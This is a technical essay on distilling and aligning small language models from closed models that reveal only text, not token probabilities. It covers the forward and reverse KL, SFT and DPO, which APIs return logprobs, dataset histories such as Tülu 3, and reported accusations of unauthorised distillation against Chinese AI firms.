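# Aligning small models on responses sampled from models whose probabilities are hidden

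## What is hidden when a closed model returns only text?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Many developers of small language models use closed models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as teachers. A closed model runs on its provider's servers, and developers send it prompts and receive responses through an application programming interface (API).

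Developers use these responses to teach the student skills and to align it, which means training it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The student imitates some responses directly, while others are used in comparisons between a better answer and a worse one. In both cases the developer has the teacher's text but usually lacks the probabilities the teacher assigned to it. Some training methods require those probabilities, as do some of the mathematical guarantees proved for such methods.

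### From tokens to whole responses

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

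The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a response with probability 0.36. Such products shrink quickly, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. API documentation calls each of these logarithms a "logprob".

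The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the distribution that produced the training responses. It depends on the teacher's weights and also on the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filter between the model and the developer.

Responses are on-policy when they come from the model being trained and off-policy otherwise, so a teacher's responses are off-policy for the student. One consequence is exposure bias. During training the student continues text that the teacher began, but in use it must continue its own text, including any early mistakes.

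Coverage is the condition that the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ gives enough probability to every response the student may produce. It can be written as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\le C\,\pi_b(y\mid x)$ for every response $y$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's policy and $C$ is a constant of moderate size. This means the importance weight $\pi_\theta/\pi_b$ is at most $C$. If the student gives a response once in 100 tries and the behaviour policy gives it once in a million, $C$ must be at least 10,000, and a dataset with a few samples per prompt will almost certainly lack that response.

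### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the student gives to the responses in a dataset, token by token. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of prompts and responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, describe SFT on a teacher's text as the standard way to distil a closed model.

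SFT has a close link to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions. The forward KL averages over the responses of the teacher, or more exactly of the behaviour policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[\log\pi_b(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term of the forward KL contains the hidden probabilities, but it does not depend on the student's weights, so training can ignore it. The remaining term is the SFT loss. A developer who has only text can therefore minimise the forward KL without knowing its value.

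The reverse KL averages over the student's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_b(y\mid x)\big]$$

This time the hidden term does not drop out. The responses in the average change as the student changes, and computing the average requires the teacher's probability for each one, even though the teacher may never have written any of them.

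The two measures also lead a small student to behave differently. The forward KL grows large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes, so minimizing it spreads the student over everything the teacher does. The reverse KL grows large when the student writes things the teacher would almost never write, so minimizing it concentrates the student on the part of the teacher's behaviour that it can match. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a toy teacher that has several peaks over ten possible outputs and a student that can form only a single bell curve. Imitating samples spreads the student across all the peaks, while training with feedback on its own outputs concentrates it on the peaks it can match.

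Comparisons need a different loss. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, $y^+$ (chosen) and $y^-$ (rejected). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a policy on such pairs without a separate model to score responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

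The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now holds preference pairs. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the student before preference training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student near the reference.

At the start of training, the student is identical to the reference policy, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$, the difference inside the brackets becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Every probability in the formula comes from the student or the reference policy. The developer has the weights of both, and can therefore compute the loss on text from any source, including a closed model.

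### Three levels of access

*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes three levels of how much a teacher reveals and proves that each step up allows faster learning in the worst case.

| Access | What comes with each response | Zhao and Zhu's term | What the developer can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing more | Hard labels | The SFT and DPO losses |
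| Sampled-token probabilities | The probability of each token that the teacher chose | Partial soft labels | Also the total probability of the teacher's own response |
| Full next-token distribution | The probability of every token in the vocabulary, at every position | Soft labels | Also the exact gap between teacher and student at each position |

Text-only access is also called "black-box" access, while "white-box" usually means access to the full distribution or to the weights. Some APIs fall between the lower two rows of the table because they return the probabilities of the sampled token and a few of the most likely alternatives.

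The table does not show whether an API can score text that its model did not write, which matters for the reverse KL. An API may report probabilities only for tokens that its own model has sampled. A developer can then compute the total probability of a teacher's response but not of a student's. Scoring the student's response requires either the teacher's weights or an API that accepts finished text and returns its probability.

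Zhao and Zhu used an OpenAI model as an example of each level. Anyone can download GPT-2 and read off its full distribution. An early API for GPT-3 returned the log-likelihood of every generated token. In 2023, the chat API for GPT-4 returned only the response. Zhao and Zhu saw a trend in which providers tended to reveal less about more powerful models.

### Why repeated sampling does not recover the probabilities

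A developer with text-only access could try to estimate the probability of a response by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often that response comes back. This works for short answers. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

Long responses are another matter. Take a response of 1,000 tokens whose typical probability, in the sense of the geometric mean, is 0.7. Its total probability is

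$$0.7^{1000}\approx 10^{-155}$$

If a 1,000-token response has a probability of about $10^{-155}$, a developer who sees only text would need on the order of $10^{155}$ samples to expect to see it a second time. A billion samples would bring the expected number of repeats to about $10^{-146}$. With sampled-token probabilities, the developer could get the natural logarithm of the response's probability, about −357, from a single call by adding up the 1,000 logprobs.

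A rough guess at the typical token probability doesn't help much in estimating the probability of a whole response. If the true figure is 0.71 and the developer assumes 0.70, the calculated probability of a 1,000-token response is too low by a factor of about 1.4 million. An open model that resembles the teacher can supply estimates for each token, but small errors in the same direction compound in the same way.

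A slower method is to estimate the probabilities one token at a time. The developer supplies the opening of the response as if the model had already written it (called prefilling), samples the next token repeatedly, and then moves on by one position. With 1,000 draws at each of 1,000 positions, one response would take a million calls, and rare tokens would need more draws. The method also requires the provider to allow prefilling. Google has stopped allowing it, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a request that ends with text in the model's turn now produces an error on those and later models.

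### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

OpenAI offers only text from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to `none`, which turns off reasoning before an answer. Astra and 6.1 Sol don't have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so the rules don't prohibit requests for sampled-token probabilities from those three models.

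Experience with the previous generation suggests that such access can be patchy. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and got the probability of each sampled token. Requests for two or more alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1 but at first produced server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, although one user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. A poster in an earlier thread, *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, also gives 20 as the maximum and warns that the probabilities disappear when the model calls a function. So even a successful request returns far less than the full distribution. Turning reasoning off also changes the model's policy, so the resulting probabilities do not apply to responses from the stronger setting, with reasoning on.

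Google offered this access and later withdrew it for its Gemini 3 models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Developers using previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro later began to receive the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model", which one of them quoted in a post titled *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* Another developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply on Google's forum was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended.

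The same developer could still get probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already been using them. LossFunctionary found, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer Interactions API has no field for token probabilities. Google again replied that this was intentional. The Decoder covers the API in *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*.

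Whether Gemini 4 hides its token probabilities is less clear. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026, the feature lists for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon include caching, file formats and thinking levels, but not token probabilities. These models probably return only text, though an omission from release notes is weaker evidence than an error message.

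The evidence about Claude comes from researchers rather than Anthropic's documentation, but it is consistent over time. In 2023, Zhao and Zhu listed Claude 2 among the models whose APIs return little besides generated tokens. In 2026, Chen and colleagues grouped Claude with GPT-5 as teachers from which a developer can obtain only text.

### The rest of the behaviour policy

A developer who receives only text lacks both the model's token probabilities and information about the choices that affected the text. The provider or an earlier collector made those choices and may not have recorded them.

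One such choice is the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Someone who reuses a public dataset may not know which system prompt its collector used, and text from a chat product also reflects any instructions the provider added. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown formatting, and offers a ready-made prompt that asks for plain paragraphs. A collector who used that prompt would gather visibly different text from one who didn't, even though the weights were the same.

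Sampling settings change the probabilities directly. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 end up at roughly 0.84 and 0.16. The setting `top_p` keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches $p$ and discards the rest. Developers used to set both values themselves, so they could record them. Google now ignores both settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to reject them in future generations. OpenAI requires developers to remove them whenever reasoning is on.

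The provider's own sampling settings may alter the model's distribution. One participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that OpenAI had imposed a `top_p` of 0.98 on some models. This is a user's inference, but such a cut would reduce coverage because discarded tokens have a probability of exactly zero. If it removed 1% of the probability at a typical step, an uncut copy of the same model would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of generating 1,000 tokens without using a discarded one.

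Output filters remove whole responses. According to Google's *Generating content*, the Gemini API blocks prompts and responses that fail its safety thresholds, and applies default thresholds if the developer sets none. If a filter blocks a fifth of the responses to a prompt, each surviving response becomes 1.25 times as likely in the collected data, and the blocked ones never appear. This gap is awkward for safety training because the student may well produce the kind of harmful responses that the filter removed.

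Model updates can also go unnoticed. On October 8, 2026, Google began to route requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Google announced both changes in its changelog, but a collection script would have kept running without an error and stored the new model's responses under the old name. The alias `gemini-flash-latest` moved in January 2026 and again by May, so a script that used it from December to June would have drawn on at least three models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's default version as `gpt-6-astra`, with no date, so a stored label could not distinguish one set of weights from a later one.

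Hidden reasoning raises a deeper difficulty. Many current models write out a line of reasoning before the visible answer, and providers summarise it or withhold it. OpenAI lets developers request the reasoning tokens in encrypted form, so that they can send them back in a later turn without being able to read them. If $z$ stands for the reasoning, the probability of the visible answer is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

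with one term for every line of reasoning the model might have followed. A provider that returned a probability for each visible token would be giving $\pi(y\mid x,z)$ for the one $z$ that happened to occur. That can be close to 1 for an answer the reasoning has already settled, even when other lines of reasoning would have led elsewhere. The full sum has far too many terms for anyone to compute, the provider included, and sampling many lines of reasoning gives only an estimate.

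A dataset collected over months, or by several people, combines all of these. Its behaviour policy is a mixture:

$$\pi_b(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}w_k(x)\,\pi_k(y\mid x)$$

Each $k$ is one configuration of model weights, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort and filter. The policy $\pi_k$ is the distribution of responses under that configuration, and $w_k(x)$ is the share of responses to prompt $x$ that came from it. Even if a provider restored token probabilities, they would describe only one current configuration, so a developer with an older dataset would still lack the other policies in the sum and often the shares $w_k$.

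## Which open models were trained on closed models' responses?

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, developers began training open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on closed models' text. Some published their datasets, so outsiders can trace which model wrote what, but most did not. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reported that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data as of November 2024. Post-training is the set of stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The record is therefore detailed for a few research models, but for the best-known open-weight models it consists mostly of partial disclosures and accusations.

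### The first datasets, 2022–2023

In *Self-Instruct* (December 2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a pool of 175 tasks written by people and had it write more, along with the answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the resulting set of about 52,000 instructions and their answers.

Stanford researchers used the same procedure to train a different model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. To make Alpaca, in March 2023, they trained it on 52,000 instructions and responses written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which cost less than $500 to generate. Within weeks, Vicuna's developers trained a larger LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. People had written the prompts, and ChatGPT had answered under whatever system prompt and model version OpenAI was running at the time. Vicuna's developers never released the exact dataset,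 according to Lambert and colleagues, and later projects mostly used a reproduction by volunteers.

These datasets were all for supervised fine-tuning. UltraFeedback, from autumn 2023, is a preference dataset. It took about 64,000 prompts from existing collections, gathered four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and used GPT-4 to score every response. Only three models in the pool were closed (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), but several of the others, including Alpaca and Vicuna, had been trained on text from OpenAI's models.

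Hugging Face trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from October 2023, in two steps. It first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. It then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, using the highest-scoring of the four responses to each prompt as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response. Many later open recipes use the same two steps.

Intel labeled the roughly 13,000 pairs in its Orca DPO dataset without using a judge to compare the answers. The chosen answer always comes from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and the rejected one from Llama 2 13B, so any pair in which Llama gave the better answer is mislabeled.

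### Writing responses, judging them and writing prompts

These datasets use closed models in three ways, but only using them to write responses creates an unknown behaviour policy. When GPT-4 writes a response, the developer cannot compute that response's importance weight.

If the student writes the responses and GPT-4 only scores them, the developer can still compute the probability of each response from the student's weights. Keeping the best of several responses changes the distribution in a way the developer can work out. For example, if the student gives a good answer in 40% of attempts and the judge reliably picks the best of four, the chosen response is good with probability $1-0.6^4$, or about 87%.

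A closed model that writes prompts changes which questions appear in the dataset. The SFT loss, the DPO loss and the importance weight use only the probability of a response given the prompt, so they can be computed without the probability of the prompt itself.

UltraFeedback contains responses from 14 open-weight models and from three closed ones, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard. Someone with the original system prompts and sampling settings could download the open-weight models and recompute the probabilities of their responses, but could not do the same for the closed models.

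### Tülu 3

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example of how much closed-model text a careful open recipe contained in late 2024. Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 at three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and published the data for every stage.

The SFT mix has 939,344 prompts. The team generally kept an existing response if a person or a frontier model had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. GPT-4o also wrote about 220,000 maths problems and their solutions. It wrote 35,000 Python exercises, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved, and 30,000 instructions with checkable constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs. To keep the problems varied, the team put a different persona from a set of about 250,000 into each request.

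Another 100,000 conversations between GPT-4 and real users, and 50,000 safety prompts with new responses from GPT-4o, bring the total to about 435,000 examples, or 46% of the mix. The true share is higher because text from OpenAI's models also appears in other parts of the mix, such as a set of 107,276 coding examples. The team removed responses that mention a model or its developer, presumably so that Tülu would not identify itself as ChatGPT.

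For preference training, Lambert and colleagues updated the UltraFeedback pipeline. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of open and closed models. GPT-4o rated each model's response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. The full collection has 354,192 pairs, and the 8B model was trained on 271,409 of them.

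In the pairs that Lambert and colleagues call on-policy, one response comes from the student and the other from another model, so half of the responses in these pairs are off-policy in the sense used here. Of the pairs built on reused SFT prompts, 19,444 are of this kind and 96,911 contain only other models' text.

The behaviour policy is odder for one subset, about 20,000 pairs that teach precise instruction-following. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt $x$ to relax one constraint, and the response to the rewritten prompt $x'$ became the rejected response to $x$. The rejected text therefore came from $\pi_b(y\mid x')$, but the DPO loss pairs it with $x$. Even if GPT-4o's full token probabilities for that text were available, they would be conditioned on $x'$, not $x$.

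The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained a student on each set of labels and averaged each student's benchmark scores. The average was 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.2 with labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 70B's labels gave the lowest average, 56.6. The team chose GPT-4o because it was cheap and easy to use.

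### The move to open-weight teachers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that shows its reasoning, so developers no longer needed a closed model to get long worked solutions. DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning text and released them as R1-Distill. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that this was plain SFT on the teacher's text, which also works with a closed teacher. But because R1's weights are open, anyone with enough hardware can compute the probabilities R1 assigns to that text.

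OpenThoughts, a collaboration that builds reasoning datasets, released 1.2 million examples in June 2025 with responses from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team. In November 2025, Ai2 used OpenThoughts data in Olmo 3, the successor to its earlier open models. For the reasoning version's preference pairs, Ai2 took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This repeats the Orca design, except that both models have open weights.

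| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | Nobody |
| Vicuna's conversations | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | Nobody |
| UltraFeedback | Existing collections | 17 models, three of them closed | GPT-4 |
| Orca DPO pairs | Existing collections | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 13B | Nobody |
| Tülu 3 preference pairs | People, existing collections and GPT-4o | Open and closed models, and the student | GPT-4o |
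| Olmo 3 reasoning pairs | Existing collections | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Nobody |

Some open models are still trained on closed models' responses. Volunteers post small Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, under names that credit Claude Opus for the models' reasoning. Since providers often summarise or withhold a model's reasoning, some of the training text may be a summary of Claude's reasoning.

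Large developers have meanwhile adopted a method that closed models cannot support at all. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, tends to erode skills from earlier stages. Developers therefore train a separate expert for each domain and then combine the experts in one student. The student writes a response, and the expert for that domain grades every token. With $k(x)$ for the expert that covers prompt $x$, the loss is in its simplest form

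$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{k(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

This is the reverse KL, with a different teacher for each domain. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the expert assigns it 0.06, that token contributes $\log 10\approx2.3$ and training pushes the student away from it. If both assign it 0.6, the token contributes nothing. An RL reward, by contrast, is usually one number for the whole attempt.

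Developers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. According to a Hugging Face survey, the name comes from MiMo-V2-Flash. The survey also covers DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more than ten teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student because they are copies of the same base model, each with extra training in one field. GLM-5's teacher is an earlier version of the model, used to restore skills lost during training. For Qwen3, a large model grades smaller ones, which its developers say takes about a tenth of the computing time that RL would need.

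A developer who owns the expert can compute the denominator, but the Claude and GPT APIs do not score a student's text in this way. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that authorised distillation may use the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, while unauthorised distillers often have only its outputs. Each DeepSeek-V4 expert goes through SFT before its RL, so text from a closed model can still enter at that earlier stage.

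### Accusations of undisclosed use

In a letter to a US House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation, Reuters reported in The News. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the companies that have made similar accusations.

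Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

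Some of this traffic would not have produced responses for a student to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model for RL by having it grade answers against a rubric, and distillers in general also want new tasks for RL. In both cases, the student trains on its own text. In other requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such text has a different distribution from the reasoning that actually led to an answer, which further complicates the behaviour policy.

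Anthropic based its attributions on account and network data that outsiders cannot check. Its counts measure what the companies collected, which may differ from what they trained on. The evidence is most direct for MiniMax, because Anthropic observed the requests before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

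In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusations in a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They list the American models that each company allegedly used. Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to the summary of the advisory in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

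Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Most of the twelve models came out after that, and two of them, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), came out after the stated period had ended. The agencies may mean later updates of V3 and R1, but the advisory does not distinguish these from the originals. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

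The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.

### Replies and published evidence

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. DeepSeek's researchers had told referees for *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model's web data contained text from such models, so the base model could have learned from them indirectly. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on Anthropic's June letter when Chen and Zhang wrote about the letter.

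In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days was a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported the exchange and outside experts' complaints that the officials had given no evidence. If Xian's dates are right, Fable 5 can have contributed little to K3. The dates have no bearing on the agencies' later claims about older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

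China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and says some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Olmo 3's use of Qwen responses is a documented example of American developers learning from a Chinese model. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that others build products directly on Chinese open models, though this need not involve distillation. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

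Chinese researchers have published accounts of some of their use of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model on plans GPT-4o had written for coordinating AI agents.

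These papers are firmer evidence than the accusations because the people who did the work wrote them. However, they cover specific projects and do not establish what the main Qwen releases were trained on. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

### Terms of service

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but it can breach a developer's contract with the model's provider. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. US officials call some distillation intellectual-property theft. Several experts Shen quotes reject that label because a model's output has no copyright. Chinese regulators told their American counterparts in July 2026 that distillation was a standard technique.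 They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

Some open projects avoid data with doubtful permissions. Lambert and colleagues left ShareGPT, and the part of UltraFeedback that came from it, out of Tülu 3 because users had posted the conversations without agreeing that others could train on them. They replaced it with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a clear licence.

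### How much closed models contributed

A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither side offered a measurement.

Nathan Lambert, who led the work on Tülu 3, takes the second view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He argues that closed models' text matters mainly in early SFT, where it gives a model its first reasoning patterns or a start in a new field such as research-level physics. After that, developers still have to generate and filter more data and run a lot of RL. Using a top closed model throughout RL is too expensive, and the gain would be modest because grading in RL is messy. As developers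 put more effort into RL, SFT accounts for a smaller share of performance.

Tülu 3 fits the historical half of this argument. In 2024, the 8B model averaged 60.6 across Ai2's benchmarks after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RL, so RL added only 0.4 points. Developers have expanded RL a great deal since then. But the points added at each stage imperfectly measure what SFT contributes. If RL strengthens behaviors that SFT introduced, skipping that SFT might lower the final score by far more than the SFT stage appeared to add.

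Lambert also considers the numbers in Anthropic's accusations too small to matter much in RL. That is plausible for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, since Lambert estimates that SFT datasets contain about a million prompts. It is less plausible for MiniMax's 13 million. An agent may make dozens of requests during one coding task, so the number of separate tasks would be lower, but even at 50 requests per task there would be 260,000 tasks, which is still a substantial dataset.

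Finally, Lambert argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. OpenThoughts got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scores higher on benchmarks. If open-weight teachers work as well as closed ones, developers can do without Claude and GPT, and will have the teacher's probabilities too. An open teacher may itself have been trained on a closed model's responses, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's before it wrote responses for UltraFeedback. Developers can use the teacher's weights to compute the probability of everything it writes, but not to work out how much of its behaviour came from the closed model.

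## How much can a student learn from samples alone?

Supervised fine-tuning would recover the teacher's whole distribution without using any of its probabilities if the student had unlimited samples and could copy the teacher exactly. In practice, datasets are finite, and most students are much smaller than their teachers.

### Why imitation needs no probabilities

The hidden term in the forward KL does not depend on the student. It equals minus the entropy of the behaviour policy, which measures how varied the teacher's responses are, and it vanishes from the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change the weights:

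$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\sum_y \pi_b(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The teacher's probabilities still appear in the middle expression as weights on the responses, but we don't need to know them because sampling applies the weights. A response that the teacher gives 70% of the time makes up about 70% of the dataset, so the SFT update, which is a plain average over the $n$ collected responses, weights it correctly.

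Suppose the teacher chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the student starts at 0.5 for each. The SFT loss starts at 0.693 and can fall only to the teacher's entropy, 0.611. The difference, 0.082, is the forward KL at the start of training. A developer who sees a loss of 0.65 but cannot see the teacher's probabilities cannot tell how much of that loss training could still remove and how much is the teacher's entropy.

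The gradient of the reverse KL keeps the hidden term:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The sign of the log ratio determines whether training makes each of the student's responses more or less likely. In the example, the log ratio is −0.34 for the first answer, so training makes it more likely, and +0.51 for the second, so training makes it less likely. Without $\pi_b$, the developer does not know even these signs. Some methods build a substitute for the missing term from text alone.

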